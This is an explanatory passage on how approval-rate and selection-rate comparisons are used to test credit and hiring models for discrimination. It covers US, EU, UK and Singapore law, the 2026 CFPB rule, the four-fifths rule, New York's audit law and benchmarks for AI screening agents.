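The regulation's test comes from employment law, where the person bringing the claim must prove the first and third points and the employer must prove the second. The table shows how the test applies to the lender in the running example and to the earlier lender that decided by postcode.

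| Step | Single cut-off of 60% | Approval by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | 67% of A approved, 33% of B | 70% of A approved, 30% of B |
| Business need | Yes, loans below the cut-off lose money | No, people in both areas are equally likely to repay |
| Less disparate alternative | None that earns as much | Not needed, because the practice already fails |

The first lender has a good defence despite its large gap, because equal approval rates would lower its profit and so meet its need less well. The second lender has no defence, because postcode doesn't help it predict repayment. In a similar example from the old commentary, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but the rule would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

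Demographic parity difference, or the ratio of approval rates, therefore helps establish only the first step. A court would look at the gap again in the third step, but only to compare alternatives that meet the lender's need, and the lender wouldn't have to eliminate the gap.

### Why separate cut-offs are legally risky

The lender in the running example could equalise its approval rates with cut-offs of 70% for group A and 50% for group B, but it would then refuse some people in A whom it would approve if they belonged to B. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB rule that ended the effects test, explains that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. The Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system but has no such exception for race or sex.

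A lender that can't use group membership might in effect guess it from other characteristics, as in the rule Zeng and colleagues describe, but that may not be any safer legally. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion still counts as disparate treatment if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Deliberately lowering the cut-off for probable members of group B seems to fit that description.

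Lenders can avoid most of this risk by using group membership only to compare finished models. Adding a fairness penalty during training is harder to classify, because the lender uses group data to build the model but not to score individual applicants. The CFPB ended the effects test partly because it was concerned that the test encouraged lenders to consider protected characteristics when developing policies. Opponents replied that the agency hadn't given any examples of this.

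### How lenders test their models

US lenders often begin with the ratio of approval rates, which they call the adverse impact ratio. The lender in the running example has a ratio of 0.50, well below the four-fifths threshold that many lenders borrow from employment practice.

The ratio depends on the cut-off, so lenders also compare scores directly. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the running example, the average predicted probabilities are 70% and 50%, and the standard deviation within each group is about 17 points, so the standardised mean difference is about 1.2 (20/17). It doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is useful to lenders that haven't chosen one or that use scores to set interest rates. But because it compares only averages, it can miss large differences in approval rates.

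If the tests show a sizeable gap, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap. To find one, the lender trains many versions with different variables and settings, discards those that predict noticeably worse, and compares the gaps in the rest. None of the versions uses group membership as an input.

This can work because models that make the same number of mistakes don't always make them about the same people. Suppose two models each refuse 80 people who would have repaid, and otherwise make identical decisions about 600 applicants in each group. The first model refuses 20 of these people in group A and 60 in group B, and the second refuses 40 in each. Switching to the second narrows the gap in approval rates by almost 7 points without more mistakes overall, though 20 more creditworthy people in group A are refused.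 The German study by Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin found a decision tree that passed the gender test and also predicted better than one that failed.

A lender that compares hundreds of models will find some with small gaps by chance. It therefore needs to check the chosen model on applicants it didn't use in the search.

### The monitoring of Upstart

In 2019 the CFPB published results from tests that Upstart, a company whose models assess personal loan applications, had run on its own model. Compared with a more traditional model, Upstart's approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

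These figures show wider access to credit, but they don't show smaller gaps between groups. Suppose a lender approved 40% of one group and 20% of another, and both rates rose by a quarter, to 50% and 25%. The adverse impact ratio would still be 0.50, but the demographic parity difference would grow from 20 percentage points to 25.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticised Upstart for using information about applicants' education. Upstart then agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found a gap in approvals between Black and white applicants large enough to justify looking for alternative models, and identified one that would narrow the gap. When the monitoring ended, the two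 sides still disagreed about how much accuracy a model can lose and still count as a real alternative.

That disagreement concerns the weakest part of the legal test. The old commentary referred to means that meet the lender's need "as well", but it didn't specify how closely an alternative must match the lender's current model. If an alternative halved a lender's gap and cost it 2% of its profit, the lender could say that the model was worse, and a critic could say that the loss was smaller than the lender's uncertainty about next year's defaults. Demographic parity difference can't settle the argument, because it measures only the reduction in the gap.

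### The 2026 rule

The CFPB's new rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now provides that the Act doesn't apply the effects test. Previously, the lender that approves by postcode could be liable because this practice hurt group B and had no business justification. Now someone would have to show that the lender chose postcode in order to treat people differently by group.

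The agency's main argument is about the wording of the Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not only to the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statutes cover actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the housing statute covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and the CFPB concluded that these words don't refer to effects.

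The CFPB also rejected the evidence behind the old regulation. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied entirely on this history. In the CFPB's view, a committee report can't make up for words missing from the statute.

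The CFPB's third argument is about the law's purpose. It thinks fear of liability could deter lenders from adopting policies that would expand access to credit but affect groups differently. It also raised doubts about whether disparate impact is constitutional, but reached no conclusion.

### The case against the rule

The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them from individuals, and a majority opposed it. Opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* three years before Congress put it in the credit statute. They also noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Under the Act's section on punitive damages, courts must consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the section may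 simply distinguish degrees of intent.

A harder problem for the agency is that *Inclusive Communities* also covered the housing statute's section on home loans, which bans discrimination "because of" race and does not mention effects. The CFPB answered that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and the credit statute contains nothing like it. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a part of the decision that the Court explained only briefly, as the CFPB acknowledges.

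Opponents also overstate their case at times. NCLC refers to fifty years of consistent judicial authority, but by the CFPB's count only two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers disparate impact, and neither analysed its text. Two others assumed that it does without deciding the question, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts have had the final say on what a statute means, so the rule doesn't settle the matter.

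The practical argument against the rule is strongest for automated decisions. Many commenters warned that intent is hard to prove, particularly with complex models. A lender might never notice that a variable works against one group, and it has less reason to check if the rule covers only intent. Supporters of the rule replied that lenders already have an incentive to approve every creditworthy applicant. That incentive is weak for small groups, as in the earlier example of the lender with poor data on group B.

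A gap in approval rates can still be a signal in a case about intent. One industry commenter accepted that some parts of a disparate impact claim could serve as evidence of disparate treatment. Others asked the CFPB to clarify that statistical differences alone wouldn't be enough.

### Lawsuits and other agencies

Opponents have filed two lawsuits to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May 2026 in the federal court for the District of Columbia. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB analysed the costs and benefits inadequately and allowed only 32 days for comment, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. In the suit, the plaintiffs don't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

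The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October in Massachusetts. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. They object to the end of disparate impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrictions on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to NCLC's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The first case was still under way when they sued (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

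Rouzer also cites evidence that mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in ways the data don't record, as they did in the study by Bhutta and colleagues.

Like the CFPB, other federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on it as far as possible, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has dropped it from its examinations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race,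 according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The test requires a lender to justify a gap in approval rates, and a lender that can do so doesn't have to change any decision. The FTC's second argument would be convincing if the test required equal rates, because the lender in the running example could then comply only by using separate cut-offs or by lending badly. The argument is stronger as a concern about how lenders are likely to behave. A lender that wants to avoid an expensive court case may prefer to narrow its gap until nobody asks for a justification. In practice, the gap would then be treated as something lenders have a duty to reduce, rather than as a signal that calls for a justification.

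### The law that remains

Disparate impact claims are still possible for mortgages and other home loans, including home equity and home improvement loans, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interprets the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB can't change. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but NCLC points out that this wouldn't undo the Court's decision.

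For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers now depend mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators had passed a bill that would let the state step up its own enforcement.

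Massachusetts applied these ideas to automated underwriting in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. The state used differences between groups as a signal, since it objected to an input to the model and the lack of testing, not to a failure to reach equal approval rates.

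A national lender will probably keep calculating approval gaps, because it would still need the figures for its mortgages and for borrowers in some states, and one set of tests for all its products may be simpler than several. Several industry groups told the CFPB that lenders would probably continue, and asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for this purpose.

### Special purpose credit programmes

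US law came closest to favouring equal access in an exception that lets lenders consider group membership. The Act allows special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people with particular social needs. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender could set one up for a class of people who probably wouldn't get credit by its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. The lender needed a written plan and could restrict the programme to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex.

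The lender in the running example could have used such a programme to lend to the 100 people in group B with a 55% chance of repaying, while keeping its usual cut-off for everyone else. This would have halved the gap and cut the lender's profit by 5%, without taking loans away from anyone in group A. The law allowed lenders to run such programmes but did not require it.

The 2026 rule removes this option for most purposes. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They can still use some other protected characteristics, such as age, but they need evidence that each participant would otherwise have been unable to get credit because of that characteristic. NCLC expects the new conditions to end for-profit programmes in practice. The requirements for non-profits haven't changed.

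Federal agencies have also withdrawn their encouragement of the programmes. The CFPB rescinded its guidance on them in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 joint statement that had encouraged lenders to offer them, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

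### Credit scoring under EU law

European law makes a similar distinction to American law. Direct discrimination is treatment based on a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective and proportionate justification. An approval gap can help show that disadvantage, but the lender can still justify the practice.

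The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validition and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Chhun and colleagues argue that this duty includes checking the system's outputs, because the Act addresses the effects of using the system. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap. European standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements but are behind schedule. Their standards will cover all industries, so they are unlikely to deal with questions specific to lending.

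Measuring a gap requires data on group membership, which European lenders often don't have. The banks and insurers that the French supervisor consulted in 2025 mostly collected only gender, age and place of residence. The AI Act lets developers process more sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once it is no longer needed. In July 2026 the EU was still discussing changes to this provision.

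The EU's consumer credit rules require lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a borrower's income, expenses and financial situation, and prohibit them from using information from social networks. Chhun and colleagues explain that these rules mainly aim to prevent unaffordable loans, whereas the AI Act is aimed more at preventing wrongful refusals. A lender that approved many likely defaulters to equalise its approval rates would find it hard to reconcile this with its duty to protect borrowers from too much debt.

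### The French discussion paper

Chhun and colleagues conclude that neither French nor EU law appears to require demographic parity in finance. They wrote their paper at the ACPR, the French supervisor, as a basis for public consultation, and it does not represent the ACPR's official position.

The strongest apparent counterexample to this conclusion is the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, in which the EU's highest court banned insurers from setting premiums by gender, even where statistics showed a difference in risk. The ruling restricts only what insurers put into their models and does not require equal outcomes. Insurers may still use characteristics related to gender if these are objectively relevant to risk, such as a car's engine size, so men and women can still pay different premiums on average.

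The paper contrasts this with the United States, where it says regulations have traditionally required demographic parity. That overstates the US requirement, because even at its strongest, the effects test let a lender keep a gap in approval rates that it could justify.

Chhun and colleagues suggest that a company choose its fairness metric by asking three questions:

1. **Does any regulation require demographic parity?** If so, the company has to use it.
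2. **Do the groups differ substantially?** Demographic parity is suitable only if their risk levels and other relevant characteristics are fairly similar. If the groups' base rates diverge, separation or sufficiency is generally preferable.
3. **Which kind of reliability matters more?** Sufficiency suits a lender that mainly wants its approvals to be equally reliable in every group, while separation suits one that mainly wants to avoid refusing good borrowers.

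The answer to the second question depends on why the groups differ. If the differences reflect risks that a lender may legitimately consider, they favour sufficiency. If the differences come mainly from past bias or social inequality, they suggest separation, because sufficiency could lead the lender to be much stricter with the disadvantaged group.

This advice leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. Separation relies on repayment records that may themselves be biased, as the paper acknowledges. It also usually requires different cut-offs for different groups, so rejecting demographic parity as a target doesn't remove the conflict between equalising results and ignoring group membership when making decisions. The paper notes that EU law in principle prohibits treating people differently because of their gender, so a lender might not be able to set different cut-offs for men and women.

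The paper's advice on governance is easier to apply. It recommends that a company's board set the general policy on fairness, instead of leaving the choice of metric to data scientists. The company would record why it chose a metric, how much accuracy it lost by doing so, and which remaining differences it accepts. The institutions at the ACPR's workshops were probably among the most advanced in France, yet their work on fairness was recent and limited, and they wanted clearer guidance from supervisors.

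### The UK and Singapore

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination but sets no standard metric or threshold for detecting it. Courts and regulators judge each case on the evidence and the justification for the practice. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders' conduct, has rules called the Consumer Duty that expect firms to consider how their systems affect customers. Effects that matter, according to Chhun and colleagues, include excluding certain people from credit and giving vulnerable customers worse terms. A large approval gap could therefore lead the regulator to ask questions, but equal rates wouldn't show that a firm had treated its customers well.

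Singapore has gone further in telling firms how to measure fairness, though its guidance isn't binding. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data. It later worked with financial companies on a project called Veritas, which produced a fairness assessment method and free software that calculates the metrics.

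Under the Veritas method, a firm uses decision trees to help it choose a metric for each use, and documents any trade-offs. The regulator expects more thorough checks of systems that could do more harm. In its view, leaving protected characteristics out of an AI model and assuming that the results will be fair is no longer adequate.

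## Why is the same comparison used more readily in hiring?

US lenders took the four-fifths threshold from employment practice, where federal agencies have compared groups' selection rates (the hiring equivalent of approval rates) since 1978. Employers have used the comparison more readily than lenders, partly because good work is harder to measure than repayment and partly because US law gave them more reason to. The federal government began to withdraw support for the practice in 2025.

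### The four-fifths rule

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to the text in the federal regulations, from the EEOC (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies' official guide, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, gives an example with four groups:

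| Group | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 |

Only the American Indian rate is below the threshold. The rule allows a larger gap in percentage points when the highest group's rate is higher. If that rate is 60%, another group's rate can be up to 12 points lower, but if it is 10%, the other group's rate can be only 2 points lower.

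A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, but the employer should then check each part of its selection process, such as a test or an interview, for adverse impact. If it wants to keep using a part that has an adverse impact, it should validate that part by producing evidence that it is related to the job, for example that test scores predict performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

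When the ratio for the whole process is above four-fifths, the agencies usually don't ask for evidence of validity. An employer could therefore use a worthless test to choose people and still pass, as long as the test was equally worthless for every group.

The Guidelines deal better with the question of who applies. If a recruitment drive lowers a group's selection rate by attracting applicants who aren't typical of that group, the agencies may disregard a low ratio. They may also find adverse impact despite a good ratio if the employer discouraged one group from applying. But employers don't have to compare combined subgroups, such as Black women and white men. The agencies reason that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That may often be true, but in the earlier example there was a 50-point gap between subgroups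 even though the rates were equal for both groups and both sexes.

### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The agencies call the rule a "rule of thumb" because the ratio can mislead in both directions. Their guide has an example of each. The second uses national percentages, to which the table adds a sample of 1,000 people per group:

| | Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Ratio | Gap, with 95% margin |
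|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) | 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%) | 0.75 | 5 points, give or take 18 |
| Rule against arrest records | 960 of 1,000 non-Hispanic white people (96%) | 900 of 1,000 Hispanic people (90%) | 0.94 | 6 points, give or take 2 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies wouldn't assume adverse impact here unless the pattern continued over time.

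The arrest-record rule passes, but the gap is statistically significant and would be even with only about 140 people in each group. The gap is also large in practical terms, because the rule disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often as non-Hispanic white people. The agencies would treat the rule as having an adverse impact.

The Guidelines rely mainly on the ratio because significance tests often miss large differences in small groups. If an employer hired 10 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.50, but the gap wouldn't be statistically significant. In very large groups, the tests pick up even tiny differences. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% would differ significantly, so the Guidelines also take into account whether a small difference matters in practice.

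*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) says that courts place more weight on significance tests than on the four-fifths rule. Judges also have to decide which population to use for the comparison. If a fire service recruits across New York City to staff stations in Brooklyn, for example, the right population might be the city's or Brooklyn's.

### From a rough guide to a definition of fairness

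Watkins and colleagues object that computer scientists have turned this rule of thumb into a definition. They trace the change to a 2015 paper that defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if one group's rate of positive outcomes was no more than 0.8 times the majority group's. This definition leaves out the employer's justification and applies to any decision, not only hiring.

It also compares each group's selection rate with the majority's instead of the highest group's. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants, who are the majority, 80% of Asian applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The Black selection rate is 0.83 times the white rate, which passes, but 0.63 times the Asian rate, which fails the original rule.

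Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools in 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. The seventh, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, but they found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. The threshold is still used in work on hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the dominant US legal test for adverse impact and describes a ratio below 0.80 as failing it.

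The mistake can lead an organisation to replace a lawful policy with an unlawful one. Suppose the lender in the running example treated 0.8 as a target. If probabilities were spread evenly within each band, the most profitable way to reach it would be to set cut-offs of about 66% for group A and 53% for group B. The lender would then approve 57% of A and 46% of B, and its profit would fall by 22. It could have justified its original cut-off, but separate cut-offs for each group would probably count as disparate treatment.

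### New York's published ratios

New York City requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios but doesn't set a pass mark. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer can't use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the audit and notices to candidates. The audit reports the ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to do anything about a disparity.

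The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and the two can produce very different ratios. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. Recruiters then hire 40% of the men it passed and 30% of the women. Overall, the employer hires 20% of men and 13.5% of women, a ratio of 0.68.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones.

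By September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had avoided the tools. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they could find from the law's first 16 months.

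The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, the Comptroller said in a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

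Enforcement may be improving. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year. The warning is about the department's work in general.

Defenders of a simple public number can point out that it allows outside scrutiny, because anyone can read a published ratio and ask the employer to explain it without seeing the model or understanding how it works. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows thinks the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. People who see a low ratio have grounds to ask that question, though they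 can't answer it from the ratio.

This is a good reason to publish the figure, but not to treat 0.8 as proof of fairness. New York's experience also suggests that publication achieves little if employers can decide whether to publish and nobody has to respond to a bad result.

### A vendor that builds its models to pass

Some vendors design their products around the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics, a hiring-technology company, assessed candidates with computer games. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how the company trained a model for each role on the game results of top performers, then scored candidates by how closely their results matched. Pymetrics tested every model against the rule before delivering it to a client.

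In 2021 a team of outside researchers audited pymetrics. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that they asked whether the company had implemented the four-fifths test correctly, and whether any assumptions about its data or training could undermine it. They called the audit cooperative because pymetrics' employees introduced them to the system, helped with the code and supplied the information they requested. They concluded that the company had passed, "subject to the qualifications and limitations" they set out.

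These checks show whether the company did the test properly, but not whether people who do well in the games do well in the job. Under the Guidelines, an employer usually has to show that link only if its ratio is too low, so an employer using a model built to pass may never have to answer the more important question. The current top performers may also be a poor standard if managers have favoured people like themselves.

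A test before delivery can't guarantee the ratio once the model is in use either. The client's applicants may differ from the people in the test data, and its recruiters may choose unevenly among the candidates the model recommends.

### Testing language models that screen applicants

Researchers now apply the same ratio to language models. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, on invented profiles whose names suggest a race and sex. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, as the original four-fifths rule does, rather than with white men's by default. Its lending tests also record the interest rate tier, so they can detect an agent that approves two groups at the same rate but charges one more interest.

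The paper describes the test as a pre-deployment screen. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a proper audit would use the employer's actual applicants. A test that changes only names would miss other causes of a gap, such as a model that marks down anyone with a career break. The earlier experiment that changed only the race on loan applications has the same limitation.

Failing the test is more informative with invented profiles than with real ones, because if two sets of applications are identical except for the names, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap. A model that selected 60% of one set and 51% of the other would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.85, but in a large test that gap would be strong evidence that the model was responding to race or sex. The rule makes sense for choosing which employers to investigate, but it is much too lenient for this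 kind of experiment.

The ratio also does not show why a model rejected a particular person. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* accepts group ratios as the right target for compliance but proposes auditing individual decisions as well.

### The federal retreat

In June 2026, a year after President Trump's order against disparate impact, the Justice Department advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push them to base decisions on race. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

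The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide promotions, and white firefighters outscored others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, with three restrictions:

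- **Business need.** The employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.
- **Cause.** The person suing must show that a specific practice caused the disparity.
- **Alternatives.** That person must also identify another practice that would work equally well with less disparity.

The Guidelines give some basis for the concern about incentives. Validating a test can be expensive, and an employer whose ratio is above 0.8 usually doesn't have to do it, so adjusting the numbers may be cheaper. But the opinion overstates the case when it calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", because an employer with a validated test can keep a gap of any size.

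The first restriction would also remove much of the protection, because the opinion presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to job performance.

The opinion could also create a problem for vendors, because it treats even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. A vendor that adjusts its models until they meet the four-fifths rule might fit that description, although its purpose is to comply with federal guidelines.

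On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures (NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). In October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Later that month the EEOC revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records (Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). The guide's example of a harmful rule that passes the ratio test involves such records.

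None of this changes Title VII. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Employers can therefore still face disparate impact claims, but there is less federal enforcement, and there may soon be no federal guidelines on how to measure adverse impact.

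### Lawsuits and state laws

Two lawsuits are testing whether makers of hiring software can be liable. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reported in October that *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is about whether job applicants' scores count as consumer reports, which would trigger disclosure duties. The second case could give applicants more information about how a tool scored them, even if the tool selected every group at the same rate.

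Holding vendors responsible could make selection rates more useful as evidence, because a vendor's tool may score applicants for many employers, while a single employer may hire too few people for a reliable ratio. The Guidelines already let agencies consider how a procedure performed elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small.

New state laws mostly regulate disclosure and human involvement. Since 1 October, Connecticut has required employers to state whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. A California bill, which Mills described as awaiting the governor's signature, would stop employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers. As Mills describes them, neither sets a minimum selection ratio. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that California's regulators were paying closer attention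 to tools that screen candidates.

### Which differences between jobs and loans matter?

Job performance is hard to measure, and selection rates can be compared without measuring it. That is a good reason to rely on them more in hiring than in lending. A lender can usually find out whether a borrower repaid, but an employer may have only supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may rate people differently for the same work. To check for equal opportunity, the employer would have to know which rejected applicants would have done well, when even its ratings of the people it hired are open to dispute.

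But hiring and lending differ here only in degree. Lenders also don't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, and repayment records can be biased. Uncertainty about performance is a reason to compare selection rates as a first check, but not to require them to be equal, because it isn't evidence that qualified applicants are equally common in every group.

The possible harm to borrowers is a good reason for more caution in lending. Someone who does a job badly still earns wages until they leave, although a dismissal can hurt their career. A borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. When an employee performs badly, more of the harm falls on the employer, except in jobs such as flying planes, where poor performance endangers others. This difference matters when an organisation decides whether to close a gap, but it is not a reason to avoid measuring the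 gap.

Employers and lenders have different data about applicants because of legal rules. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records by race and sex, and agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer with too few workers from some group has no records. The law generally bars most US lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting this information, so they have to estimate it. Race is no harder to record for a car loan than for a mortgage, and mortgage lenders have reported it for decades.

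Employers may soon hold less of this data as well. In July the EEOC moved to end the yearly workforce demographic reports that it has required from tens of thousands of private employers for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports cover workers, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. The applicant records that can be used for this depend on the Guidelines, which the agency wants to rescind.

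Another difference unrelated to fairness is the wording of the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 but never added it to the credit statute. If an employer selected staff by postcode, with no evidence that it predicted performance, rejected applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim under federal law. Someone refused a car loan because of their postcode would now have to prove intent or rely on state law.
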